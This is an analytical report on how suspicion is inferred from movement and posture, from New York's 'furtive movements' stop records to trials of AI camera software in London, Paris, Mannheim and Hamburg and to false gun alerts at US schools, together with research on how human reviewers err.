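New York's police provide the largest record of what happens when officers act on suspicious movement. After each stop, officers had to tick their reasons on a form, and one of the options was "furtive movements". In 2013 a federal judge ruled in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* that the city's use of stops was unconstitutional. Her opinion, Scheindlin (2013), covers 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012.

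Officers ticked "furtive movements" on 42% of the forms for stops that did not follow a radio call from 2004 to 2009, and on nearly 60% in 2009. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) counted 274,645 stops marked "furtive movements" in 2012.

Stops were 18% more likely to lead to an arrest when officers had not ticked the box for furtive movements, which shows that officers' other reasons for stopping people were better. The figure covers only people whom the police had already stopped, so it does not prove that people who move furtively are more innocent than other pedestrians.

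Officers frisked people in about half of all stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks, but the opinion gives no separate figure for "furtive movements" stops. Officers may also have used the term for different movements on different forms. Scheindlin called it vague and subjective, and pointed to research suggesting that officers who are looking for crime are more likely to see signs of it. One officer with an unusually high number of stops ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms over three months.

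Officers ticked the "furtive movements" box more often for Black and Hispanic people, though Scheindlin found no evidence that Black people move more furtively than white people. Officers also found weapons less often on the Black and Hispanic people they stopped or frisked than on the white people. The figures below on stops for suspected weapons come from *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016), and those for 2014 to 2017 come from *Stop-and-Frisk in the de Blasio Era* (Dunn and Shames, NYCLU, 2019).

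| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops with "furtive movements" ticked, 2010 to June 2012 | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| All stops that found a weapon, January 2004 to June 2012 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon that found one, 2011 to 2012 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Frisks that found a weapon, 2014 to 2017 | 5.7% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

A lower success rate suggests that officers stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence, but it could also partly reflect place. Police stopped people most readily in high-crime areas, where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Goel and colleagues found that, among people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, white people were 4.5 times as likely as Black people to have one across the city, but 2.0 times as likely on average within the same area and type of location. After further adjustments for factors such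 as age and time of day, they estimated that 3.8% of white people stopped in the same circumstances as Black people would have had a weapon, compared with 2.5% of the Black people stopped.

The remaining gap suggests discrimination, although researchers using other methods have disagreed about its size, and some found no bias. The research organisation RAND concluded in 2007 that the racial disparities were fairly small, but it also reported that white people frisked in 2006 were 70% more likely to have a weapon than Black people frisked that year.

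The number of recorded stops fell by 98% between 2011 and 2017, and by 2017 "furtive movement" was no longer a choice on the form. Between 2014 and 2017, officers found a weapon in 6.5% of frisks, about four times the earlier share. Officers probably had better reasons for the stops they still made. Some may also have begun leaving fruitless stops unrecorded, which would make the share look higher than it was.

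Judges have continued to accept vague signs of suspicion since the form changed. *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing* (Mejia, 2026) examined 146 New York appeal decisions from the decade after the ruling. In more than 75%, the courts relied on signs such as furtive movement, running away, "blading" (turning one side of the body away from an officer) or being in a high-crime area. Appeals mostly concern people on whom police found something, so these decisions are weak evidence of how often such signs mislead.

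### What local knowledge can fix

The obvious remedy is to have people who know a place label the examples. NormViz offers some evidence that training on local norms helps. Training a small open model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 generated images with explanations of local norms raised its share of correct pairs from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash. Gestures were among the areas that improved. But the model still failed on most pairs, and it got worse on Argentina. Humans had not checked the training images, so the experiment did not show how much local labellers would add.

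Asking several people also helps, provided that the designer keeps their disagreements. In MC-SIGNS, at least one judge called the gesture offensive in 221 of the 288 pairs, and at least one called it harmless in 165, so the judges disagreed about at least 98 pairs, about a third. A majority vote would hide this and teach the model that each gesture has one certain meaning. If three labellers in five think a clip shows a threat and two think it shows a greeting, the system could abstain and ask a person to look.

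Keeping labellers' disagreements cannot correct an error they all share. For example, five security guards may all think an autistic man looks suspicious. Including autistic people among the labellers would help, but the best check is to find out what the man actually did.

Another remedy is to tell the system where it is. This is necessary, because the meaning of a ring of thumb and forefinger depends on the place, but it is not enough. The NormViz prompts named the country, and the best model still failed on three quarters of the pairs. The country is also a crude guide to what a person means by a gesture, because a station in Athens is full of tourists and emblems vary within Greece.

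Guessing each passenger's culture from their appearance would not solve that problem. Efron found that assimilated people in New York had given up the gestures of their parents' communities. Guessing would also make ethnicity a factor in judging danger. In 2012, officers at Boston's airport complained that this was already happening in SPOT, saying that colleagues were singling out Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern passengers.

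Place can become a ground for suspicion in the same way. New York's stop form had a box for being in a high-crime area. Officers ticked it on about 55% of forms in both high-crime and low-crime areas, and stops were 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when they left it blank. Goel and colleagues report that police found weapons on about 1% of the Black people they stopped in public housing on suspicion of carrying one. They estimated that the figure would have been 2% if officers had stopped the same people for the same reasons on the street, so officers seem to have needed less evidence to stop someone in public housing.

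A system can use location to interpret a gesture, for example by treating an open palm as an insult in Greece. It can also use location to adjust its threat estimate for everyone there. The second use can be legitimate, because people are more likely to be a threat in some settings, such as a locked depot at night. But if a higher estimate is based on records that reflect where police have looked hardest, the system will flag more people there, and the extra stops will seem to confirm that it was right.

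Police stop records are risky training data. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) uses "furtive movement" as an example of a recorded reason that may stand in for discrimination. A program that learns to predict when officers would tick that box also learns what makes them suspicious and whom they suspect.

A program trained on the results of past stops can do better. Goel and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a stop would turn up a weapon. They estimated that the police could have made only the most promising 6% of the weapon stops and still found half of the weapons. Fewer Black and Hispanic people would have been stopped for nothing. One of the most useful signs was a suspicious object, which officers could describe and check more easily than a movement. Because the program learned only from people whom officers had chosen to stop, it could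 identify pointless stops but not people the officers had overlooked.

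## What happened when such systems watched the public?

Unlike police stop records, trials of camera software cover everyone who passes, and the people running them can count every alert. Operators in London, France and Germany have run such trials since 2018. They mostly did their own checks of whether alerts were correct, and none reliably measured how many real threats the software missed.

### Raised arms at Willesden Green

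The London trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023 at Willesden Green, an outer London station with many passengers and few staff. TfL connected its existing cameras, which were about 20 years old and had no microphones, to image-recognition software provided through the telecoms company Virgin Media O2. Station supervisors received the alerts on a computer or an iPad.

Staff and specialists considered 77 possible uses and settled on 11. Before launching each trigger, the project team acted out the behaviour so the software could learn it. For weapons, a police firearms officer posed around the closed station with a machete and a handgun. TfL's totals include alerts set off by these simulations.

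TfL fell back on raised arms as a proxy for aggression, partly because of the training data it would have needed to detect aggression directly. Employees who felt threatened and could not use a radio could also raise both arms to call for help.

| Trigger | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Entering a closed area | over 7,000 |
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
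| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Leaning over the platform edge | 39 |
| Weapons | 6 |

Staff reported no workplace violence during the trial, so none of the 66 raised-arms alerts matches a reported attack on an employee. It is unknown how many of these alerts were triggered by passengers, because some came from simulations. Without a reported attack, the trial also could not show whether the raised-arms trigger would detect a real one. The six weapons alerts presumably all came from simulations, since TfL knew of no real weapons at the station.

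Some triggers detected exactly what TfL had asked for but still wasted supervisors' time. One gate at the end of a platform set off an alert whenever a train terminated and its driver walked through, so TfL removed that gate from the system. It also turned off the litter trigger, which accurately detected newspapers and paper cups. TfL switched off the bicycle and scooter triggers because they raised too many false alarms. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter and had a similar problem with bicycles.

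The fare-evasion trigger flagged people who followed someone else through a gate. At school travel times, many of them were children with their parents. TfL marked such alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate.

Staff valued several of the alerts and found those about closed areas extremely useful. The software also detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, and wheelchair users, so staff could assist them at a station without a lift. Supervisors made many more announcements asking passengers to step back from the platform edge. Rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances also set off the alert for a person on the floor. TfL regarded this as a chance to help them, but whether such an alert is welcome depends on how staff respond.

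The system raised over 44,000 alerts. It closed about 25,000 automatically and sent over 19,000 to supervisors, about 55 a day. Supervisors did not have to use the system. They acknowledged over 60% of alerts, but the number fell in the later months. Some responded hours or days late, so TfL set the system to close any alert that nobody had answered within an hour. An employee raising both arms for help could not rely on a supervisor seeing the alert in time.

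Fare evasion was the one area where TfL looked for cases the software had missed. The project team watched hours of recordings to find them, then retrained the software on those examples. Fare-evasion alerts rose sharply afterwards, which suggests the earlier version had missed many people. The main text of TfL's review gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for raised arms or any other trigger.

### The Paris Olympics

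France ran a much larger trial around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games. A law of May 2023 allowed software to analyse security-camera footage in real time at major sporting, recreational and cultural events, and banned face recognition. The fullest account is *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of an evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) that the law required. The committee included politicians and representatives of the services using the software.

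There were four users: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris metro operator RATP, and the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they tried the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The law's implementing rules permitted eight triggers:

- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- movement in the wrong direction
- excessive crowd density
- sudden crowd movement
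- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall

Fighting was not on the list of event types. An alert showed which camera it came from and the type of event, but did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered it. RATP would have liked it to, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without the software influencing them.

The Comité d'évaluation distinguished two kinds of false positive. A technical false positive is an error by the software, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag. An operational false positive is a correct detection of something that does not matter, such as an authorised worker on the tracks. The operators' figures for correct alerts usually include operational false positives.

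It is sometimes hard to say whether an alert is false. If the software flags a suitcase that has stood alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the camera's view, it has followed its rule, although nobody has abandoned the suitcase. SNCF decided that objects with hidden contents, such as bags, were worth checking, but brooms and buckets were not.

| User and period | Trigger | Alerts | Technically correct | Relevant to security |
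|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 305 | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 | 21 |
| SNCF, all 56 days | Forbidden area | 893 | 660 | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 359 | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 21 | not given |
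| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 4 | not given |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 2 | not given |

RATP's alerts were technically correct 75% of the time, but only 14 of the 2,085 alerts, or 0.7%, were relevant enough to go to its security control room. This was partly because an unusual number of police, staff and volunteers were already in the stations. Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts, 168 were technical errors, most of them caused by station furniture. Another 81 correctly detected cleaning and maintenance equipment, and SNCF considered the remaining 21, or 8%, relevant. The police produced no statistics for the Olympics because officers had not yet used the software enough.

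The triggers for forbidden areas and wrong-way movement worked best but still made mistakes. In a flat image, the head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the tracks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, wind-blown branches, animals and insects set off alerts. Results for crowd movement are hard to judge because operators set the thresholds so high that the software almost never reported any. RATP had no crowd-movement alerts during the Olympics and one beforehand, at a Taylor Swift concert.

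The software was much worse at judging posture. When the Paris police tested fall detection, the program confused people with any object of similar size, and the police dropped the trigger before the Games. In Cannes, the software once mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. It also had trouble telling people who had fallen from people who had chosen to sit or lie down. The abandoned-object trigger sometimes mistook people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, for objects.

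Only Cannes tested gun detection. During its film festival in May 2024, an outstretched arm or someone scratching their nose could set off a gun alert. The software also missed some of the guns police officers were carrying, especially those held close to the body. Results improved at the Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and the supplier had adjusted the settings. The software then detected soldiers' rifles and toy guns, but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. After one weapon alert, officers went to the funfair and found a blunt katana that someone had won as a prize.

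The system at the Cannes festival raised 37,194 alerts from only 17 cameras, with one police officer on duty per shift to check them. Officers dealt with 25,639 of the alerts, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene.

Measuring what the software missed would have required people to watch the footage and compare it with the alerts. The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked for such checks on samples, but only some operators carried them out, and only occasionally. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in a closed area, but nobody checked whether it had missed any others until the committee asked. The police then confirmed that there had been only two. The committee also wanted staff to leave bags, enter closed areas and simulate fires in real conditions to see whether the software would react.

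Very few alerts led to an arrest or a fine. SNCF fined one person for entering a closed tunnel. After another alert, police arrested someone who had been on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord and had gone under a train. RATP issued no fines, and Cannes made no arrests. The committee counted seven interventions by SNCF and one by the Paris police that would not have happened without the software. Only some of the 62 cases that RATP staff referred to their control room over the whole trial led to an intervention, although RATP's statement describes them all as interventions. The interior ministry had committed about €886,000 to the software by January 2025.

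Most of the people who used the software still wanted to keep it. In an internal SNCF survey, five of the six video operators supported further trials, and one told the committee that false alarms did not bother him because he always understood their cause. All of SNCF's operators had volunteered for the trial, so they may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues. A Paris police officer was less convinced, calling the software perhaps "the future, not the present". The officers in Cannes were sceptical after the festival but satisfied by the end of the year.

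Supporters of the software also point to benefits other than arrests. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. Every year about 14,000 abandoned objects force it to close off part of a station, and staff who spot a bag quickly are more likely to find its owner nearby. At Vaires-sur-Marne the software covered a large area that patrols could not watch continuously. The person under the train could easily have died. The committee concluded that the software had limited but real value, and was most useful for detecting people in forbidden areas, particularly at night.

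RATP staff wanted the software to detect fights as well, and SNCF's operators suggested violent acts. The French trial provides no evidence about either.

### Punches and embraces in Germany

The software used in Mannheim, developed by the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, is designed to detect violence by reducing people to stick figures and classifying their movements. The project filmed 136 scripted scenes in 2020 because no suitable public training data existed, according to the state interior ministry's reply in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023), a parliamentary paper. By 2024 the software was running on 16 of the city's 68 police cameras.

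Schabacher and Spallinger (2025), in *Human Activity Recognition*, describe how police observers in Mannheim sort the software's alerts into three groups. In a false detection, the software misjudges the movement itself. In a "technically relevant" detection, it correctly finds a kicking movement but misinterprets it, for example when someone is pushing off on a skateboard. The police do not count this as a false alarm. The third group contains correct detections of behaviour that concerns the police.

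In one case the software reported a punch when a nursery teacher pointed at something. Her arm overlapped with a child's head in the picture, although the child was standing well away from her. In the square outside the main station, the software struggled to tell embraces from choking. It also had trouble with children because they wrestle, fall over and wave their arms. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance*, which Schabacher and Spallinger quote, reports that officers initially switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements.

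Mannheim has published no error rates. In December 2023 the ministry called the results "very reliable and robust", but said in the same reply that the project used alarms only to develop the software and kept no records that would show how many were right. Human observers were still finding the incidents. In the first ten months of 2023 they found 552 that concerned the police, fewer than two a day across the whole camera network. Officers responded immediately to 334, of which 185 were suspected crimes.

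Many residents nevertheless approve. In a survey of 5,487 people in 2022 and 2023, 58% said the video surveillance made them feel safer, up from 51% in 2020. The survey did not test whether the software finds assaults. The system could not help during an attack on the market square in May 2024, because the police had turned the cameras off for a political rally.

The only detailed count comes from Hamburg. From 21 July to 17 September 2023, its police ran the Mannheim software on four of the 22 cameras at Hansaplatz, a square where many homeless people spend time. They wanted to find out whether software trained in one city would work in another without further training. According to Euro Security, the triggers included hitting, kicking, pushing and onlookers gathering. Alerts went to the local police station.

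The software raised about 1,140 alerts, roughly 19 a day. Eleven were relevant to the police, and one of these involved a crime. It missed one other dangerous situation, so officials reported a hit rate of 92%, or 11 out of 12. With so few incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. The hit rate also leaves out the other alerts, and only about 1% of all alerts were relevant to the police. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg* reports that after the trial, an interior ministry spokesperson said the benefit of spotting danger early could be taken as given.

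The figures came up again at a hearing of Berlin's state parliament on 1 June 2026 (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73*, 2026). Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, put the number of alerts at 1,400, which would make precision slightly lower. He also cited press reports that Berlin wanted three out of four alarms to be genuine.

Philipp Knopp of Chemnitz University of Technology, who had interviewed police officers and people who use Hansaplatz, said that even the Hamburg police did not consider their figures very reliable. Officers told his team that the software had flagged embraces, children kicking footballs, people with prams and people lying on the ground. Flagging people for lying on the ground particularly affects homeless people, who cannot easily go elsewhere. Knopp said the exact number of false alarms at each site was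 still unknown.

Markus Müller of Fraunhofer defended the system at the same hearing. He compared it to a member of the public ringing the police, who also receive tens of thousands of mistaken calls and decide for themselves which to act on. He said the software cannot prevent the first blow, but an alert may bring officers before a shove becomes a beating. This goal is more modest than detecting intent, but the software must still distinguish a blow from a pointing arm. Hamburg's reviewers had to dismiss about 100 alerts for each one that concerned the police.

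### Gestures that look like shoplifting

The French company Veesion sells software that analyses shop-camera footage for suspicious gestures, such as putting goods into a bag or pocket. These gestures are only proxies for theft, because a customer who bags something may still pay for it, and putting away a phone looks similar. Alerts are easier to test in shops than in stations, because staff can compare them with what the customer paid for at the till. A retailer could therefore work out how often the alerts are right. Finding thefts that the software missed would take more work, such as checking stock and reviewing recordings.

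The CNIL, France's data-protection regulator, found that Veesion's software did not comply with European data-protection law. Veesion asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for an urgent suspension of that finding, but a judge refused on 21 June 2024. According to the Comité d'évaluation's summary of the decision, the 2023 law permits algorithmic analysis only to protect major events, which is not the purpose of Veesion's product. The judge ruled on legality, so the decision does not show how often the software mistakes an honest customer for a thief.

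### What the trials have in common

In London, Cannes and Mannheim, the systems produced more alerts than staff were willing or able to handle, so operators turned triggers off, narrowed the areas monitored or raised alert thresholds. Cannes raised its thresholds after the festival, and its officers then found the system much easier to work with. But Cannes did not measure how many real events the system missed, so part of the improvement may have come from real events that no longer produced an alert.

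Real incidents were also too rare for a short trial to measure the hit rate well. Measuring a hit rate of about 90% to within five percentage points would take about 140 real incidents. Hansaplatz had 12 in 59 days, so collecting that many would take nearly two years, and somebody would have to watch all the footage to find those the software missed. Staged incidents are quicker to collect, but TfL and the Mannheim project had already trained their software on acted scenes, so a test on similar scenes would mostly show how well it recognises acted scenes.

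In both London and France, staff most valued alerts about people in places where they should not be. For these alerts, the software only has to work out where a person is, because being there is already the problem. When an alert was for raised arms, a kicking movement or a person on the ground, staff still had to find out what the person was doing and why.

Supporters reply that these systems need time. The Comité d'évaluation agrees that results improved as staff learned to adjust the settings, and it considers trials of a few days too short. Schabacher and Spallinger are more suspicious of long trials because, they argue, repeated extensions get the public used to surveillance whether or not it works. Mannheim's project began in December 2018 and was due to end after five years, but the ministry extended it to November 2026 and scheduled the evaluation for early 2027.

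## How does a false alarm turn into force against a harmless person?

In the European trials, most false alarms took a member of staff a few seconds to deal with. On 20 October 2025, a false alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, led police officers to point guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos after football practice, even though three people had already looked at the alert and cancelled it.

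### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that searches camera footage for objects that look like guns. Omnilert's monitoring staff check what the software flags and forward anything that might be a gun. According to the school system's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its safety department should then either cancel the alert, which ends the matter, or validate it and notify the police. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

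Allen was waiting outside with friends for a ride home. He later said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, a CNN report. The school system published these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | The school system's director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
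| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

So the police came 17 minutes after the cancellation. They ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him, searched him and found no weapon. Allen and three friends later filed a legal complaint, which Simpson (2026) summarises in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They allege that officers also handcuffed the three friends and searched them and their backpacks, although the software had flagged only what was in Allen's hand.

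Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated how a cancelled alert could still bring armed police. The Banner, a Maryland news site, reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and zoomed in. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to reach safety staff and police had told her the grounds were clear.

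Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. A member of the department had helped to cancel it and so knew there was no gun, but the officers the department sent did not know this.

### What the investigators and the company concluded

The inspector general found that the way Allen held the bag had made it look like a threat. His hand was near his hip or pocket, at a slight angle, and the bag stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesman also blamed the lighting and the bag's colouring, and said the image still looked like a gun to most people. Allen saw the image and said it looked like a bag of chips, The Banner reports. The software is supposed to recognise objects, but when a hand half hides a small object, much of the evidence comes from the grip.

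Investigators also looked for bias against students of colour and found no evidence of it. The Banner reports that the software does not consider race or gender, but such a program can still make more mistakes about one group than another, for example because of how skin, clothing and lighting combine in a picture. Counting false alerts by race would be a better test. Allen's grandfather still thinks race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

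According to *What is Omnilalert?*, a *Newsweek* article (Matthews, 2026), the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police.

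The students' lawyers say that more than 99% of the alerts in the same record were false positives. Matthews points out that this figure is too high, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also leave out any guns the software missed. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing Omnilert for allegedly failing to detect the gunman's weapon.

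Omnilert said soon after the Kenwood incident that the process had "functioned as intended", because the software had found a possible threat and passed it to people for checking. This fairly describes the first two minutes, when the school system's reviewers recognised the mistake, but it omits the company's own reviewers, who had looked at the same image and forwarded it. In November 2026, the company said it was "truly sorry" for the fear the students had experienced, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

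It was responding to the lawsuit, which the four students filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful detention and search, and negligence. They want damages and a court order stopping the county from using such a system until it has better procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

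### A clarinet held like a rifle

Posture mattered even more at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, in December 2025. Software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student dressed up for a themed day who was carrying a clarinet in a corridor the way someone might hold a rifle. The school went into lockdown, and police searched the building until they found him. Nobody was hurt.

ZeroEyes also has people check its software's detections before it sends an alert. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told the *Washington Post* that neither the company nor the school thought the alert was an error, and that sending police had been better than not sending them. The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon.

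Both companies count an alert as correct if the object looked enough like a gun to deserve attention. By that definition, the system made no mistake in Oviedo, and students should prevent another lockdown by carrying instruments differently. Here it counts as a false alarm because the student posed no threat. The French evaluators separated these two definitions in their count, and a school comparing vendors' accuracy figures would need to do the same.

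### How "possible gun" becomes "a person with a weapon"

At Kenwood, the report of a gun sounded more certain each time someone passed it on, although nobody had learned anything new. According to the lawsuit, the software gave the object a 90% probability of being a gun. As in the earlier example of a clip marked "90%", such a score can greatly overstate the real chance when guns are rare. Omnilert's staff then "verified" the image, by which their spokesman meant that it closely resembled a gun. In the school system's procedure, the similar word "validate" means that safety staff have decided to call the police. By 7:23 the police were responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon", which no longer included the score, the doubts about the picture or the cancellation.

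People in such a chain shorten the message because radio messages must be brief and because they assume that whoever spoke before them has already checked. When a camera, a monitoring company and a principal all report a gun from the same image, their agreement adds little evidence, but an officer who hears all three reports may think there are three witnesses.

People also fail to pass on uncertainty when no software is involved. In Cleveland in 2014, a caller told police that someone in a park had a gun, but that it was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker did not pass on either remark. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving.

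Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020) tested how a dispatcher's message affects officers' decisions to shoot. In a firearms simulator, 306 police officers responded to a possible trespass, where a man quickly pulled something from his clothing and pointed it. When the object was a phone, 28% of the officers who had received no further information shot him, compared with 62% of those told that he appeared to have a gun and 6% of those told that he had a phone. Simulators involve no real danger, so these rates may not carry over to the street. But officers were randomly assigned to the messages, so the difference between the groups comes from what the dispatcher said.

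### When the reaction counts as evidence

A person who has done nothing does not expect the police. Allen recalled thinking "Me?" He put his hands up without knowing what was going on. According to the students' complaint, one officer later told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

Running from several armed strangers would have been understandable, but the officers would probably have taken it as a sign of guilt. They might also have misread someone who froze, reached for a phone to film them, or turned to pick up a bag. A deaf student might not hear the order, and an autistic student might take longer to respond.

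The likelihood ratio shows why such reactions are weak evidence that a person is armed. Suppose that half of armed people and half of harmless people would freeze or hesitate when officers pointed guns at them. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so this reaction should not change the officers' estimate that the person is armed. If 30% of armed people and 20% of harmless people would run, running multiplies the odds that the person is armed by only 1.5. An officer who starts from the dispatcher's statement that the person has a weapon may see each of these reactions as confirmation. The stop itself caused the reaction, and nobody would have seen it if the officers had first watched from a distance.

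### Why reviewers make mistakes in both directions

Vendors and officials rely on human reviewers to prevent such outcomes. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) states that a person must check every alert because no weapon detector is fully accurate. Research on people who do this kind of work has found three weaknesses in human review.

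People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of these were slips, made by people who had got used to pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But professionals also miss more at work when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare, and also showed them the same set in a session where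 half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during their normal work and 12% in the session.

People also tend to stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in a laboratory task that most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were right. If only one alert in a hundred were real, someone who did the same would ignore almost all of them, probably including the real one. Supervisors in the London trial acknowledged fewer alerts as it went on. But Wickens and colleagues (2009) found little sign that air traffic controllers had begun to ignore real collision alerts, even though nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers already watch the aircraft on their screens, whereas a principal who gets a text message knows nothing else about the scene.

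The third weakness is deferring to a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

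Reviewers dismiss alerts too quickly when real threats are rare and false alarms are common, and accept them too quickly when they defer to the software. A reviewer who trusts the software may also miss threats by no longer looking at cameras that have raised no alert. Correcting one of these weaknesses can make another worse. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets reduced misses, mostly by making people readier to answer "yes". A gun reviewer trained this way would probably catch more guns but also forward more false alarms, such as crisp packets mistaken for guns. Telling reviewers to distrust the software would make them forward fewer false alarms but miss more guns.

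The Kenwood record shows that people did more than obey a machine. Omnilert's monitoring screened out most of what the software flagged, and the school system's safety staff rejected this alert within two minutes. The principal had not seen their decision and had little to go on except the picture. If the gun had been real and the safety staff had wrongly cancelled the alert, her call would have been the last safeguard.

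### What happens to the person stopped

Allen told a television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die. A month later, his grandfather said Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. The students allege that the handcuffs left red marks on their wrists for hours.

Researchers have studied how police stops affect larger groups, but not stops that began with a camera alert. Geller, Fagan and colleagues surveyed 1,261 young men in New York for *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (2014). Those who reported more stops, and more intrusive ones, had more symptoms of anxiety and trauma, but a single survey cannot show whether the stops caused the symptoms. Del Toro and colleagues (2019) followed several hundred Black and Latino schoolboys over time in *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops on adolescent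 black and Latino boys*. Boys whom the police stopped more often later reported more law-breaking, partly because the stops had distressed them, but boys who had broken the law more often were not more likely to report being stopped later. A stop prompted by a false alarm could therefore make some boys more likely to break the law.

### Which procedures have evidence behind them

The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had attended the original training because the school system supplied no attendance records. Training on weapon detectors across Maryland lasts between an hour and a day, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety.

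Charles County, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team, which checks them before involving the police. Its security director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described sending principals pictures of flagged students and contacting parents about toy weapons, so he evidently does not count those alerts as false. Although this is one official's account of his own system, the practice removes the step that failed at Kenwood. It also reduces redundancy. The Maryland Center for School Safety reports that districts deliberately send alerts to several people in case one misses something.

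Being able to cancel an alert is of little use if the people acting on it don't learn of the cancellation. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that schools lose control of an alert once the police are involved. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers propose logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. Nobody appears to have tested this, but at Kenwood the dispatcher would have had 11 minutes to receive the cancellation before the call came in.

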